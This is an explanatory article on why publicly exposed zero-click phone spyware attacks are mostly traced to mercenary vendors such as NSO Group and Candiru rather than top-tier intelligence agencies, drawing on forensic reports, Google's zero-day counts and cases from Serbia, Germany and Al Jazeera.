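# Why exposed zero-click phone attacks mostly involve clients of mercenary spyware firms and not top-tier agencies

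## Zero-click attacks and the record of who has been caught

A zero-click attack takes over a phone or other device without its owner tapping, opening or approving anything. The attackers are usually governments. Some build their own tools, and others buy finished ones from private firms. This trade is called mercenary spyware, and Google calls the sellers commercial surveillance vendors. The best known is the Israeli company NSO Group, whose product Pegasus has been found on the phones of journalists, human rights activists and opposition politicians.

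When a zero-click phone attack is publicly attributed, it is usually to a spyware vendor, sometimes together with its client, the government body that bought the tool and chose the targets. Top-tier agencies, meaning intelligence services that can build or commission their own tools, are named far less often. They include the services of Israel, China and the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). These agencies may attack fewer phones than one would expect, or they may attack as many as anyone but go unnoticed, or go unnamed by those who notice. The number of exposures alone is not enough to determine which.

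### From the incoming message to the implant

Phones process much of their incoming data before anyone looks at the screen. They decode a picture to show a preview, set up a call so it can ring, and add an invitation to the calendar. Each of these tasks runs the phone's code on data from a stranger. If that code has a flaw, carefully malformed data can make it run the attacker's instructions. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has released a patch.

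The first flaw seldom gives an attacker control of the whole phone. The operating system confines each app to its own sandbox, so an attacker who controls the code that draws message previews still cannot switch on the microphone. The attacker needs further exploits to break out of the sandbox and take control of the system beneath it, and the whole sequence is called an exploit chain. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the yearly zero-day review from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that several of the chains researchers discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws. The last stage of the chain is the implant, the spy program that reads messages, listens through the microphone and sends out what it collects.

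One exploit chain, FORCEDENTRY, is well documented. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines the phones of suspected spyware victims, discovered it in 2021, and Kaspersky's *The most notorious instances of commercial spyware* describes how it worked. The target's iPhone received an iMessage with a PDF disguised as a GIF animation. The PDF contained data in a particular compression format. When the phone tried to prepare a preview, the program that unpacks this format mishandled the data, which allowed the attackers' code to run. The remaining exploits in the chain then put Pegasus on the phone.

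After Apple patched the flaws, NSO Group turned to other iPhone features. Kaspersky lists later Pegasus exploits that used the Find My app, the HomeKit system for household devices and Apple Wallet objects such as event tickets, all ultimately aimed at iMessage. QuaDream, a rival that former NSO employees founded, apparently sent calendar invitations that the target never saw.

An attack that requires even one tap from the target is not zero-click. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images that exploited a flaw in a Samsung image-processing library and could give an attacker every photo and video on the phone. Samsung's software scanned new images automatically. But the images apparently arrived through WhatsApp, which is designed not to download pictures from unknown contacts automatically, so the target would have had to tap the image first. Google therefore classes the exploit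 as one-click.

A zero-click attack can leave traces even when nothing appears on the screen. Many exploits corrupt the phone's memory, and when an attempt fails, the process under attack crashes and the phone writes a crash log. The operating system also records which processes ran and how much data they sent, and an implant may appear in those records under a name that belongs to no genuine component. An implant has to send out the data it collects, so someone monitoring an office's network traffic can notice connections to an unfamiliar server. The malicious message usually passes through Apple's or WhatsApp's servers, and those companies keep records that outsiders can't see.

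Traces of infection may not last. Kaspersky notes that commercial spyware often includes tools to erase them, and that a reboot often removes the implant.

### Four steps between an attack and a name

The public learns who carried out a zero-click attack only if the attack leaves traces, somebody examines them, the examiner or the victim publishes the finding, and somebody names the attacker.

Giorgia Linardi's case got through the first three steps. Linardi is the Italian spokesperson of the German sea-rescue organisation Sea-Watch (2026), which announced in November that two forensic reports had found unidentified spyware on her iPhone. The Austrian news site krone.at's *Aktivistin in Italien wurde mit Spyware überwacht* counts at least seven zero-click infections between 27 May and 3 August 2021, and adds that Apple never warned her. The traces stayed on the phone for about five years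 before Sea-Watch commissioned a check, which it did after learning of cases at other rescue groups, according to netzpolitik.org's *„Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie“*. The case stopped at the fourth step. The spyware was neither Pegasus nor Graphite, the product of the Israeli vendor Paragon Solutions, according to taz's *Repression gegen Seenotrettung*, and Sea-Watch filed its criminal complaint against persons unknown.

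Linardi had no warning, but many investigations begin with one. Apple and other platforms send threat notifications to users they believe an attacker has targeted. Financial Express' *Did your iPhone get Apple's spyware alert?* quotes John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab as saying that some recipients then seek help, which often opens an investigation that finds many more cases. IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries*, which covers the wave of alerts that began on 29 October 2026, notes that a notification does not prove infection and that Apple does not identify the attacker.

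Naming the attacker means identifying both who built the tool and who used it, and these are often different parties. In Serbia, investigators have identified only the builder. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) found that somebody had used an iMessage zero-click exploit to put Pegasus on a student's iPhone around the turn of the year. In October, the group's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified Pegasus again, in the hacking of the rector of the University of Belgrade. *Cel puțin 14 persoane din Serbia, vizate de programe de spionaj*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, reports, citing The Guardian, that there is no evidence that the Serbian government used Pegasus against the student.

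In Germany, neither party has been named so far. Euronews' *German MPs and ministers warned iPhones have been targeted by spyware* (2026) reported the alerts on 2 November. Officials suspect a zero-click attack that needed only the target's phone number, and consider it almost certainly state-backed. The Free Press Journal's *Germany Politicians Warned Of iPhone Hack After Apple Spyware Alerts*, relaying the Financial Times, adds that the officials describe the spyware as a commercial product that several governments have used before.

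Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply:

P(named) = P(traces) × P(examined, given traces) × P(published, given examination) × P(named, given publication)

For illustration, if an attack by a vendor's client has a 50% chance of passing each of the four steps that lead to the attacker being publicly named, one such attack in 16 will end that way. If a more careful service has half that chance at each step, the figure falls to one in 256. The two could attack the same number of phones and still differ sixteenfold in the public record, even though their chances differ only by a factor of two at each step.

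### What Google counted in 2025

Google's figures are the ones most often cited to show that commercial surveillance vendors lead state espionage groups in exploiting zero-days. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They tied 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* reports that 15 were firmly attributed to vendors and 12 to state espionage groups, with 3 more likely attributable to each. The other 9 were attributed to criminals. Including the likely cases, vendors led state groups 18 to 15, the first time they had done so since Google began tracking.

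This is a narrow lead. Google has not attributed the remaining 48 flaws to any attacker, and if just four of those belonged to state groups and none to vendors, the order would reverse. Governments probably also used many of the 18 flaws that Google attributes to vendors, because it classifies these by seller. In The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google security engineer Clement Lecigne says that most of the firms Google tracks "primarily sell to nation-states".

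The total also counts flaws, so it is a poor measure of the number of campaigns. A chain of three zero-days adds three to the total even if the attacker used it on only one phone, and a single flaw adds one no matter how many people it hit. Zero-days in mobile operating systems numbered 17 in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the 2025 increase to longer chains, and part to researchers recovering complete chains where in earlier years they had sometimes found only a fragment. Both would raise the total even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

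Most of the 90 flaws do not involve phones. Google found 43 of them in enterprise software and appliances, and it gives no separate figure for zero-click attacks. It attributes at least 10 of these zero-days to groups linked to China, which continue to focus on edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls on the border of an organisation's network. Google's analysts can therefore see much of one top-tier state's activity, though mainly outside phones.

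A more basic limit is that Google can count only what someone has detected and disclosed. Every zero-day in the 2025 set now has a patch. The set omits any flaw that an intelligence service used last year without anyone noticing, and any zero-click attack that used an old flaw against a phone without the latest update. Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers, including vendors, have become better at hiding. The figures are good evidence that vendors now supply a large part of the zero-day exploitation that defenders catch, but weak evidence about how much top-tier agencies do.

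### The known zero-click cases on phones

The evidence for phones alone has to be examined case by case. The table below lists eleven of the better-documented cases that became public between 2019 and 2026, including two in which a zero-click attack is only suspected. The list is not exhaustive, and it leaves out the Samsung images because they needed a tap.

Two of the rows cover reports by security companies. The Russian firm Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation on its own staff's iPhones. The American firm iVerify reported crash logs that it read as possible signs of an attack, but Apple said an ordinary software bug had caused them.

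| Made public | Tool | How it came to light | Who was named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pegasus, through WhatsApp calls | WhatsApp detected the attack | NSO Group |
| 2021 | Pegasus (FORCEDENTRY) | Citizen Lab forensics | NSO Group |
| April 2023 | Pegasus (FINDMYPWN, PWNYOURHOME) | Citizen Lab forensics | NSO Group |
| April 2023 | Reign (ENDOFDAYS) | Citizen Lab analysis of samples | QuaDream |
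| June 2023 | Implant of Operation Triangulation | Kaspersky, from traffic on its own network | Nobody by Kaspersky; Russia's FSB accused the US National Security Agency |
| September 2023 | Pegasus (BLASTPASS) | Citizen Lab forensics | NSO Group |
| 2025 | Graphite | WhatsApp warned targets | Paragon Solutions; the Italian state as a client |
| June 2025 | None recovered; attack suspected | iVerify, from crash logs | Nobody firmly; Apple disputes that there was an attack |
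| September 2026 | Pegasus, in Serbia | Apple notification, then forensics by The Citizen Lab | NSO Group; client not established |
| Autumn 2026 | Unnamed commercial spyware, in Germany; zero-click suspected | Apple notifications | Nobody |
| November 2026 | Unidentified, on Linardi's phone | Check commissioned by Sea-Watch | Nobody |

Seven of the eleven rows list a vendor, and in five of those the vendor is NSO Group. One row includes an accusation against a top-tier agency, which came from a rival government and not from the company that found the implant. Vendors would still lead by eight to three if we counted the German attack as a vendor's, as officials there describe it, and attributed the other unsolved cases (Triangulation, the iVerify crash logs and the Linardi infection) to top-tier agencies. However, eleven cases are few, and they are not independent. The Citizen Lab did the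 forensic work in at least five of the seven vendor cases, so the table depends heavily on whose phones reach one laboratory in Toronto.

Four explanations could account for the skew, and more than one of them may be right:

1. Vendors sell the same tool to many clients with long lists of targets, so investigators have more chances to find it and, having found it once, can recognise it elsewhere.
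2. Investigators mostly examine the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians, whom the clients of vendors often target, and seldom see the phones that interest top-tier agencies.
3. Top-tier agencies leave fewer traces on the phones they attack, and they often have other ways to get the same information.
4. Some operations by top-tier agencies do come to light, but the people who publish them give no name or give only that of a vendor.

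## The first explanation: many clients, long target lists and shared tools

Even if every government that hacks phones took equal care and left equal traces, the clients of spyware firms might be exposed more often than top-tier agencies, because they attack many people with a tool that other governments are using at the same time. People who call these clients sloppy propose a further cause, that governments are careless with tools they buy.

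According to this explanation, these attacks are exposed more often because clients handle the spyware carelessly, target many people, and use the same product as many other clients. The evidence for shared products is much better than the evidence for carelessness.

### How the chance of exposure grows

Let p be the chance that a single infection leads to exposure, and n the number of infections. If the infections are independent of one another, the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one comes to light is therefore:

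P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, so the value of 0.1% behind the table below is only an illustration.

| Infections | n | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One short target list | 30 | about 3% |
| One client with a longer list | 100 | about 10% |
| A campaign the size of the 2019 WhatsApp attack | 1,400 | about 75% |
| Twenty clients with 100 targets each, all using one product | 2,000 | about 86% |

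Each of the twenty clients in the last row has only about a 10% chance of exposure through its own targets, but the product they share has an 86% chance of exposure. A client could hack its 100 targets without being detected and still lose its exploit chain because another client's attack was discovered.

When p is small, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on p multiplied by n. A careless client whose p is 1% has about a 26% chance of exposure after 30 infections, and a careful one whose p is 0.1% has about the same chance after 300. Counting exposures therefore isn't enough to distinguish the effect of carelessness from that of a long target list. Distinguishing them requires evidence about who controls the things that leave traces.

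The formula also overstates the effect of a long list when infections are not independent. WhatsApp or Apple may recognise an exploit as it passes through their servers and find the whole campaign at once. In the extreme case, where either all the infections are discovered together or none is, the chance of exposure is p whether there are 30 targets or 1,400, but a discovery reveals everyone on the list. Real campaigns fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A first discovery also raises p, because investigators with a copy of the tool know what to look for on the next phone.

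A vendor could reduce the risk by building separate exploits for each client, but the price of exploits makes that hard. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* notes that exploit chains for iPhones and similar phones often cost millions of dollars, and cites a Russian broker that offered up to $20 million for the most powerful ones. These costs give a vendor a strong incentive to sell the same chain to many clients.

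### The WhatsApp attack of 2019

In October 2019 WhatsApp and its parent company Meta sued NSO Group, alleging that the firm had used WhatsApp's servers that April and May to install Pegasus on the phones of more than 1,400 people. According to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, an account by Meta's lawyers at Davis Polk, the targets included journalists, human rights activists and political dissidents.

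TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* describes the attack based on more than 1,000 pages of trial transcripts. NSO had built a machine it called the WhatsApp Installation Server, which sent messages imitating genuine ones through WhatsApp's infrastructure and placed a fake call to the target. The messages made the phone contact another server and download the spyware without the target doing anything.

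All 1,400 attacks passed through one company's systems, so they were far from independent, and WhatsApp could find them together. The total probably combines the targets of several governments. The transcripts name Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as NSO customers, but that alone does not show which customer chose which targets.

NSO had long maintained that its clients did the hacking. In a statement quoted in BleepingComputer's *US court finds spyware maker NSO liable for WhatsApp hacks*, a spokesperson said that Pegasus was "operated solely by our clients" and that NSO's employees had no access to what it collected. But The Record reports that NSO's executives admitted under oath that the firm developed the exploits and controlled both the installation of the spyware and the extraction of data from the phone. WhatsApp's security team repeatedly blocked Pegasus, and each time NSO, not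 a client, developed a new way in. In a court filing that cites an executive's deposition, WhatsApp called the customers' role "minimal".

That last word is WhatsApp's, and WhatsApp wanted the court to hold NSO responsible. The executives' admissions deserve more weight because they damaged NSO's defence. The firm had claimed immunity because its customers were states, but the court rejected this in 2020. It also argued that it was not liable because clients operated Pegasus, and The Wire reports that the judge rejected this too. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* recounts that on 20 December 2024 the court found that NSO had broken US and Californian anti-hacking law. The technical record remains incomplete because, according to CyberScoop, NSO disobeyed orders to produce evidence, above all the Pegasus source code.

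In 2025 the court barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. CyberScoop reports that the injunction does not apply to NSO's customers. Yet NSO had warned that it could put the firm out of business. This also suggests that the customers relied on NSO to attack WhatsApp, since the order would have threatened the firm much less if they could have continued without its help.

In the WhatsApp case, NSO controlled nearly everything that could leave a trace: the exploit, the installation server and the route by which data left the phone. However careful a client was, WhatsApp would still have caught its attacks along with the others.

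### From one server to a map of clients

Spyware depends on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Some deliver the exploit, while command-and-control servers send orders to the implant and receive the data it collects. In an interview with The Record, *Ron Deibert*, the Citizen Lab's director explains that investigators can often fingerprint connections to these servers and then scan the internet for computers that respond in the same way.

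Investigators usually start from one sample, such as a malicious link, a copy of the implant or a log of an infected phone's traffic. The sample contains the address of at least one server. They contact that server and record its unusual features, for example the security certificate it presents or its reply to an unexpected request. A vendor tends to set up servers for different clients with the same software, so those servers share these features. A scan for the features can find many servers that no known victim has reported.

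Investigators then sort the servers into clusters. Servers registered together, or whose web addresses imitate news sites from the same country, probably serve the same client. Internet traffic records may also show where the operators or the infected devices are. Linking a cluster to a particular government is an inference from such clues and is less certain than identifying the product.

One sample of spyware can expose a vendor's wider operations, as happened with the Israeli firm Candiru, best known for spyware that attacks Windows computers. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (July 2021) started from a copy found on the computer of a politically active person in Western Europe. By scanning the internet, Citizen Lab linked more than 750 websites to Candiru's infrastructure. Microsoft worked on the same case and traced the attacks to two flaws in Windows. The Star's *Israeli firm’s spyware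 used against dissidents, Microsoft says* (2021) reports at least 100 targets in ten countries.

The publication affected operations unrelated to the original victim. The Slovak security company ESET had been tracking watering-hole attacks, which infect people who visit a compromised or prepared web page, and had found links to Candiru. The pages included the London news site Middle East Eye and sites associated with Iranian and Yemeni ministries. According to EVZ's *Marea Britanie afectată de atacuri cibernetice. Israelul este implicat*, ESET found that the activity stopped at the end of July 2021, soon after the Citizen Lab and Microsoft published.

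Candiru survived, and researchers could still identify its servers. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* (2025) identified eight clusters of servers. Recorded Future considered five very likely to be active, including ones associated with Hungary and Saudi Arabia. A sixth, linked to Indonesia, had been active until November 2024. The company could not tell whether the other two, associated with Azerbaijan, were still running.

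Outsiders can rarely check such a map against a vendor's own files, but a leak from Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, allowed one comparison. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that around September 2021 its researchers had mapped the servers of seven clients that were probably active. The leaked business records show that in June 2021 Intellexa had bought seven licences for TeamViewer, the program its staff used to connect to clients' systems. Each licence may not correspond to one client, but the matching numbers suggest that the map was roughly accurate.

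Exploits identify an attacker less reliably than servers do, because they may pass from one group to another. The Hacker News' *Intellexa Leaks Reveal Zero-Days and Ads-Based Vector for Predator Spyware Delivery* (2025) lists 15 zero-days that Google has linked to Intellexa. Google found one of the iPhone exploits, and the framework that ran it, in a watering-hole attack by Russian state-backed hackers on Mongolian government websites. Intellexa and the Russian group may both have obtained it from a third party.

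Fingerprinting skews the public record towards products that many clients share. Once Pegasus had been discovered, investigators who found it on another phone could name NSO Group during the same examination. A tool that one agency built for itself and used on a few phones matches no fingerprint that investigators have collected, and the attribution may stop there, as it did in Giorgia Linardi's case. Even a match identifies only the product, not the client, as in Serbia.

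### AdFection: an attack through advertisements

One organisation has twice supplied the first sample. In January 2020 the Qatari news network Al Jazeera approached the Citizen Lab after receiving suspicious messages. The researchers began monitoring the internet traffic of a journalist's phone and saw it sending data to a hostile server. The investigation eventually found intrusions on the phones of 36 journalists, according to an AFP report carried by Space Daily.

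In 2024 Al Jazeera's technical staff again noticed odd patterns, this time on devices used by some of its journalists, and the patterns continued into 2025. The network went back to the Citizen Lab, according to Digi24's *O companie israeliană specializată în tehnologia publicitară*. The Citizen Lab's resulting report, *Exposing AdFection*, published on 15 October 2026, is the first public confirmation of zero-click mercenary spyware being delivered through targeted advertisements, a technique the researchers call AdFection.

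The attackers exploited the automated auctions that fill advertising space. When a person opens a web page or an app, advertisers bid for the space within milliseconds, using data about the person's device and location. The Israeli company Discover-Tech placed such bids through a platform named Controlium. If a bid won, the advertisement contacted a server that checked whether the device belonged to a target. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Some internet ads aren’t just annoying — they’re dangerous*, the server could then return code that exploited a software flaw and installed the spyware. The advertisement could also load unseen in the background.

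The researchers used Al Jazeera's network logs to follow the attack from one company's servers to another's. Devices contacted Discover-Tech's infrastructure, then servers that Candiru used to validate a target, and finally the servers that controlled the spyware. OKdiario's *El anuncio que te infecta el móvil sin un solo clic existe* reports that the Citizen Lab attributes the spyware to Candiru with high confidence.

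More evidence came from Discover-Tech's website, where the company had left its bid records exposed. The Citizen Lab and Confiant, a New York advertising security firm, examined nearly four billion of them. Engadget's *CitizenLab details new spyware triggered by online advertising* reports that login records on the site included details of Candiru employees.

Press accounts of AdFection disagree about the victims. The National's *Israeli company used online ads to run spy operation* (2026) reports that the spyware compromised 45 Windows devices at Al Jazeera between 2024 and 2025. OKdiario and ConsumerAffairs say only that at least 45 devices were targeted. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* refers to phones. If the devices ran Windows, AdFection is a confirmed zero-click attack on computers and does not add a confirmed case to the list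 of phone attacks.

The system could also reach phones. Discover-Tech's advertisements appeared in Android and iPhone apps, and ITPro reports that the investigation linked Discover-Tech's platform to Bindecy, an Israeli firm that specialises in zero-click phone exploits, and to another surveillance vendor, Intelos. Candiru now reportedly belongs to the US-based Integrity Labs. None of this identifies the government that wanted Al Jazeera hacked, and the Citizen Lab has not named one.

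A method like this reaches very many people to infect a few. Daily Sabah's *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware* quotes Confiant's figure of roughly 10 million advertisements a day. The Citizen Lab estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of users ended up on Candiru's domains, where the attackers could profile them. Most of these people were probably never infected, but each contact left a record somewhere in the advertising system. The number of chances for exposure can therefore be much larger than the number of infections. Even so, the operation ran for at least two years before anyone published it, which suggests that each contact had only a tiny chance of exposing it.

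Other vendors have developed similar systems. A leaked Intellexa document promotes one called Aladdin, and Amnesty International believes that clients' Predator systems already supported it in 2024. Amnesty also reports that several vendors, and some governments that have built their own systems, are working on ways to infect phones through advertisements. If this spreads, vendors will share advertising intermediaries as well as exploits. Discover-Tech had links to at least three surveillance firms, so its exposure gave investigators leads to all of them.

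### Whose carelessness?

At least one client was sloppy. According to Recorded Future, an Uzbek agency that used Candiru's tools ran Kaspersky's antivirus software on its own machines and used an official domain. Antivirus programs can send suspicious files to their maker for analysis, so the agency risked giving Kaspersky its hacking tools. The agency's mistakes also led investigators to other Candiru clients, which did not have to make mistakes of their own to be exposed. Hooking Candiru cites a 2019 presentation that named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as likely customers.

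A careless client can do more damage if it runs more of the system. According to Recorded Future, some of Candiru's clients directly manage the servers that contact victims, while others manage them through intermediate servers or the anonymising network Tor. Direct management is easier to trace back to the client, so p probably differs from one Candiru client to the next. Judging by the WhatsApp case, NSO's clients ran much less of the system, so their carelessness could do less damage.

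Intellexa's arrangement lay between these two. Its clients kept the central Predator server, with all the data it collected, on their own premises, and a chain of relay servers hid the connection to it. But a leaked training video from mid-2023 shows an instructor using TeamViewer, a commercial remote-access program, to enter a live client's system. Nothing in the video suggests that the client approved the connection. TeamViewer's control panel lists at least ten apparent clients under code names such as Eagle and Falcon, although Amnesty International could not establish whether all their systems were still active.

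The staff member spends the next half-hour browsing the client's logs. They include what appears to be a real but failed attempt to infect somebody in Kazakhstan, along with the malicious link, the target's internet address and the phone's software versions. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, said through a lawyer that he had not operated "any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". The statement did not address the specific findings.

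Much of the best-documented sloppiness is on the suppliers' side. Intellexa's clients depended on the security habits of its support staff as well as their own. Intellexa recorded its training on Microsoft Teams, and the recording leaked. Amnesty's analysts used the leaked files to confirm that Predator was the spyware used in particular abuses in Greece and Egypt. In the AdFection case, Discover-Tech left its bidding records in the open.

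The Intellexa evidence applies only partly to zero-click attacks, because Predator relies almost exclusively on links that the target has to open. This gives clients an extra way to fail, since a suspicious target can pass the link on. Zero-click attacks avoid this risk. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a link on WhatsApp from an unknown number. Amnesty International attributed it to Predator from the server's behaviour and the link's characteristics. Pakistan denies the allegation.

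The client still controls mainly whom to attack, and how many people. A client that hacks a prominent journalist should expect that the journalist may ask for a forensic check, but it may not much mind being discovered. Predator remained in use after repeated exposure, criminal investigations and financial sanctions, which fell on Intellexa and its executives. A government that loses little when its spyware is exposed has little reason to keep its target list short, even if its choice of targets can look reckless or incompetent.

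Client carelessness therefore explains some exposures, such as the Uzbek one, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern well, because suppliers left much of the evidence in the WhatsApp and AdFection cases. When clients share tools, a mistake can also affect clients who didn't make it.

### Do top-tier agencies keep short lists?

This argument assumes that top-tier agencies hack fewer people with each tool than vendors' clients do together. If one agency used a single tool on 2,000 phones, its chance of exposure under the formula would be 86%, the same as for twenty clients with 100 targets each. The agency could use separate servers for separate operations so that one discovery does not lead to the next, but a long target list would still raise the chance of exposure because every infection carries its own risk.

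The best-known figure for the size of such a list comes from the US National Security Agency. In August 2013 Barton Gellman and Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post reported on a secret intelligence budget that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The budget described a programme called GENIE, which the agency expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of that year. That is about sixty times the number of targets in the WhatsApp attack.

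These implants were in computers, routers and firewalls, and the Post gave no figure for phones. The GENIE figures therefore refute the claim that top-tier agencies hack only a handful of carefully chosen devices, but they don't show how many phones those agencies hack. They are also more than a decade old.

With 85,000 independent infections and a p of 0.1%, exposure would be practically certain. For even a 50% chance that none was exposed, p would have to be about 0.0008%, or one in roughly 120,000. The infections were surely not independent, since many must have used the same tools, but a long target list alone evidently does not lead to frequent exposure. Either the NSA's implants were much harder to find than a vendor's, or the people who found them seldom published.

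Nobody outside the agencies knows how many phones they hack with each tool, and the explanation for the skew depends on that number. An agency that hacks the phones of 30 ministers and generals with one tool has about a 3% chance of exposure at the illustrative rate, so list length alone could account for much of the skew. If it hacks thousands, its low profile must come from a much smaller p. The kind of person it targets could make p smaller, because a general who suspects that his phone is infected is unlikely to send it to a university laboratory.

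## The second explanation: investigators examine the phones of civil society

That general would probably take his phone to a military security service, and a bank executive would take hers to the bank's security staff. Journalists and activists rarely have their own security staff, so they turn to outside laboratories, which publish much of what they find. If spyware vendors' clients mostly hack activists, and top-tier agencies mostly hack officials, the vendors' clients would account for most publicly known attacks even if both groups hacked the same number of phones and left the same traces.

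There is good evidence that the record of exposed attacks depends on whose phones investigators examine, but less evidence that examining other phones would expose top-tier agencies. The widest checks so far have mainly found more Pegasus.

### Who examines which phones

Three organisations that work for civil society do much of the public forensic work: the Citizen Lab, Amnesty International's Security Lab and Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a 24-hour helpline. According to Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024), the Security Lab offers forensic support to human rights defenders at risk, and such checks have confirmed attacks in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. These groups publish because they want governments and vendors to answer for abuses.

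A security service that finds a foreign implant on a minister's phone has reasons to keep quiet. It can go on watching the attackers or feed them false information, whereas publishing the discovery would prompt them to change their tools. A company that finds an implant may fear lawsuits or losing its customers' trust. Kaspersky did publish its findings on Operation Triangulation after discovering the attack on its own staff's phones, but it sells security products and gains from showing what it can detect.

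The effect on the record can be large. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose that vendors' clients and top-tier agencies each hack 1,000 phones, and that people in civil society own 400 of the phones hacked by clients but only 50 of those hacked by agencies. Suppose also that investigators examine, and publish findings on, 10% of the hacked phones in civil society. The table gives the expected number of published attacks if they do the same for all other hacked phones at three different rates.

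| Rate for phones outside civil society | Clients' attacks published | Agencies' attacks published | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43 | about 10 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5% | 70 | about 53 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |

At the lowest rate, clients appear in the record more than four times as often as agencies, although both hack the same number of phones. The gap closes as investigators examine more phones belonging to officials and executives and publish the results.

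### How investigations begin without a link

Many spyware investigations used to begin with a suspicious message. *The Spies Hacking our Phones are Going Dark*, a 2019 talk by Scott-Railton and Marczak at a USENIX conference, described how the Citizen Lab found its cases. Its researchers spent months or years building trust with communities at risk and asked people to forward any link or attachment that looked wrong. From these, the researchers could obtain a sample of the spyware and start scanning the internet for related servers.

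A zero-click attack gives the target no suspicious message to forward to investigators. Scott-Railton and Marczak warned that such attacks were becoming more common, and that legal and technical obstacles could keep investigators from getting the data they needed from a phone or cloud service, even when the owner was already suspicious. They cited two recent cases, an iMessage attack on BBC and Al Jazeera journalists and a WhatsApp attack on a human rights lawyer. Both had come to light through reporters with well-informed sources.

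A zero-click attack has no link for the target to click, so investigators need some other reason to examine a particular phone. Sometimes the reason is a colleague's case, as with Giorgia Linardi of Sea-Watch. Since 2021, it has often been a warning from Apple.

### What Apple discloses and what it withholds

Apple sends threat notifications several times a year and has warned users in more than 150 countries. It describes them as high-confidence alerts that someone has individually targeted the user, and it recommends expert help, such as Access Now's helpline. The notifications of 13 August 2026 went to users in 110 countries, and those in late October went to users in 99. Apple's support page gives the number of countries but not the number of people.

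Apple's warnings do not name the attacker. Apple also does not disclose what triggers a warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection. Access Now and the other helplines know no more about the cause than the recipient does, so they have to look for evidence on the phone. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, thinks Apple could do more, such as publishing threat reports, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know Apple issues spyware threat alerts to high-risk users?*.

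Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2023) records that Apple's warnings in October 2023 referred to "state-sponsored attackers". MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024) reproduces the wording from April 2024, which referred to a "mercenary spyware attack" instead. Apple does not explain whether it would send the same warning about a tool that an intelligence service had built for itself. If Apple warns only about vendors' products, or recognises them more easily because it has seen them before, investigations that start from its warnings will mostly find vendors' spyware, whoever owns the phone.

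The number of people who seek help also depends on how visible the warnings are. After the August wave, Access Now received 30% to 40% more requests than after earlier waves, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ отримали попередження Apple про шпигунські атаки*, which cites TechCrunch. Apple began showing the warnings directly on the iPhone in 2026, and Mohammed Al-Maskati, who directs Access Now's helpline, said this had made them harder to ignore. Some of the rise in requests may therefore be due to better delivery rather than more attacks.

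Many people who receive Apple's spyware alerts never say so publicly. In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), John Scott-Railton describes the public posts as the tip of a "huge notification iceberg". The journalists and activists who do speak up are again the people most likely to want publicity.

### Serbia in 2026, from warning to publication

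A Serbian student's phone was infected with Pegasus around the turn of the year, and the case went through every stage of this process. Apple warned the student in its August wave of notifications, more than six months after the infection.

That month twelve people who had received warnings contacted the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade. SHARE's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) reports that the group examined the phones and worked with the Citizen Lab, whose researchers confirmed the infection from forensic traces on the student's iPhone. For the other eleven, the only evidence was still Apple's warning, although the Citizen Lab advises anyone who receives one to presume that their phone is infected.

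The Citizen Lab and SHARE published the case on 2 September, 20 days after the warnings. The student had asked for it to be made public but wanted to remain anonymous, so the Citizen Lab withheld the student's name and the exact date of infection. A serving official might not be free to have a case made public in this way.

SHARE counts at least 14 targets, including the 12 people who received warnings and two others whose phones carried NoviSpy, which is Android spyware. According to the Citizen Lab's report, all 14 received Apple's warnings, but SHARE dealt with the people directly and gives a more detailed breakdown.

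The iMessage exploit may have been old. The Citizen Lab believes that Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) reports that Apple released this version in April 2025. If so, the student's phone was running software at least seven months out of date, and Google's zero-day count would omit the attack because the flaw was old. The attack became public only because somebody examined the phone.

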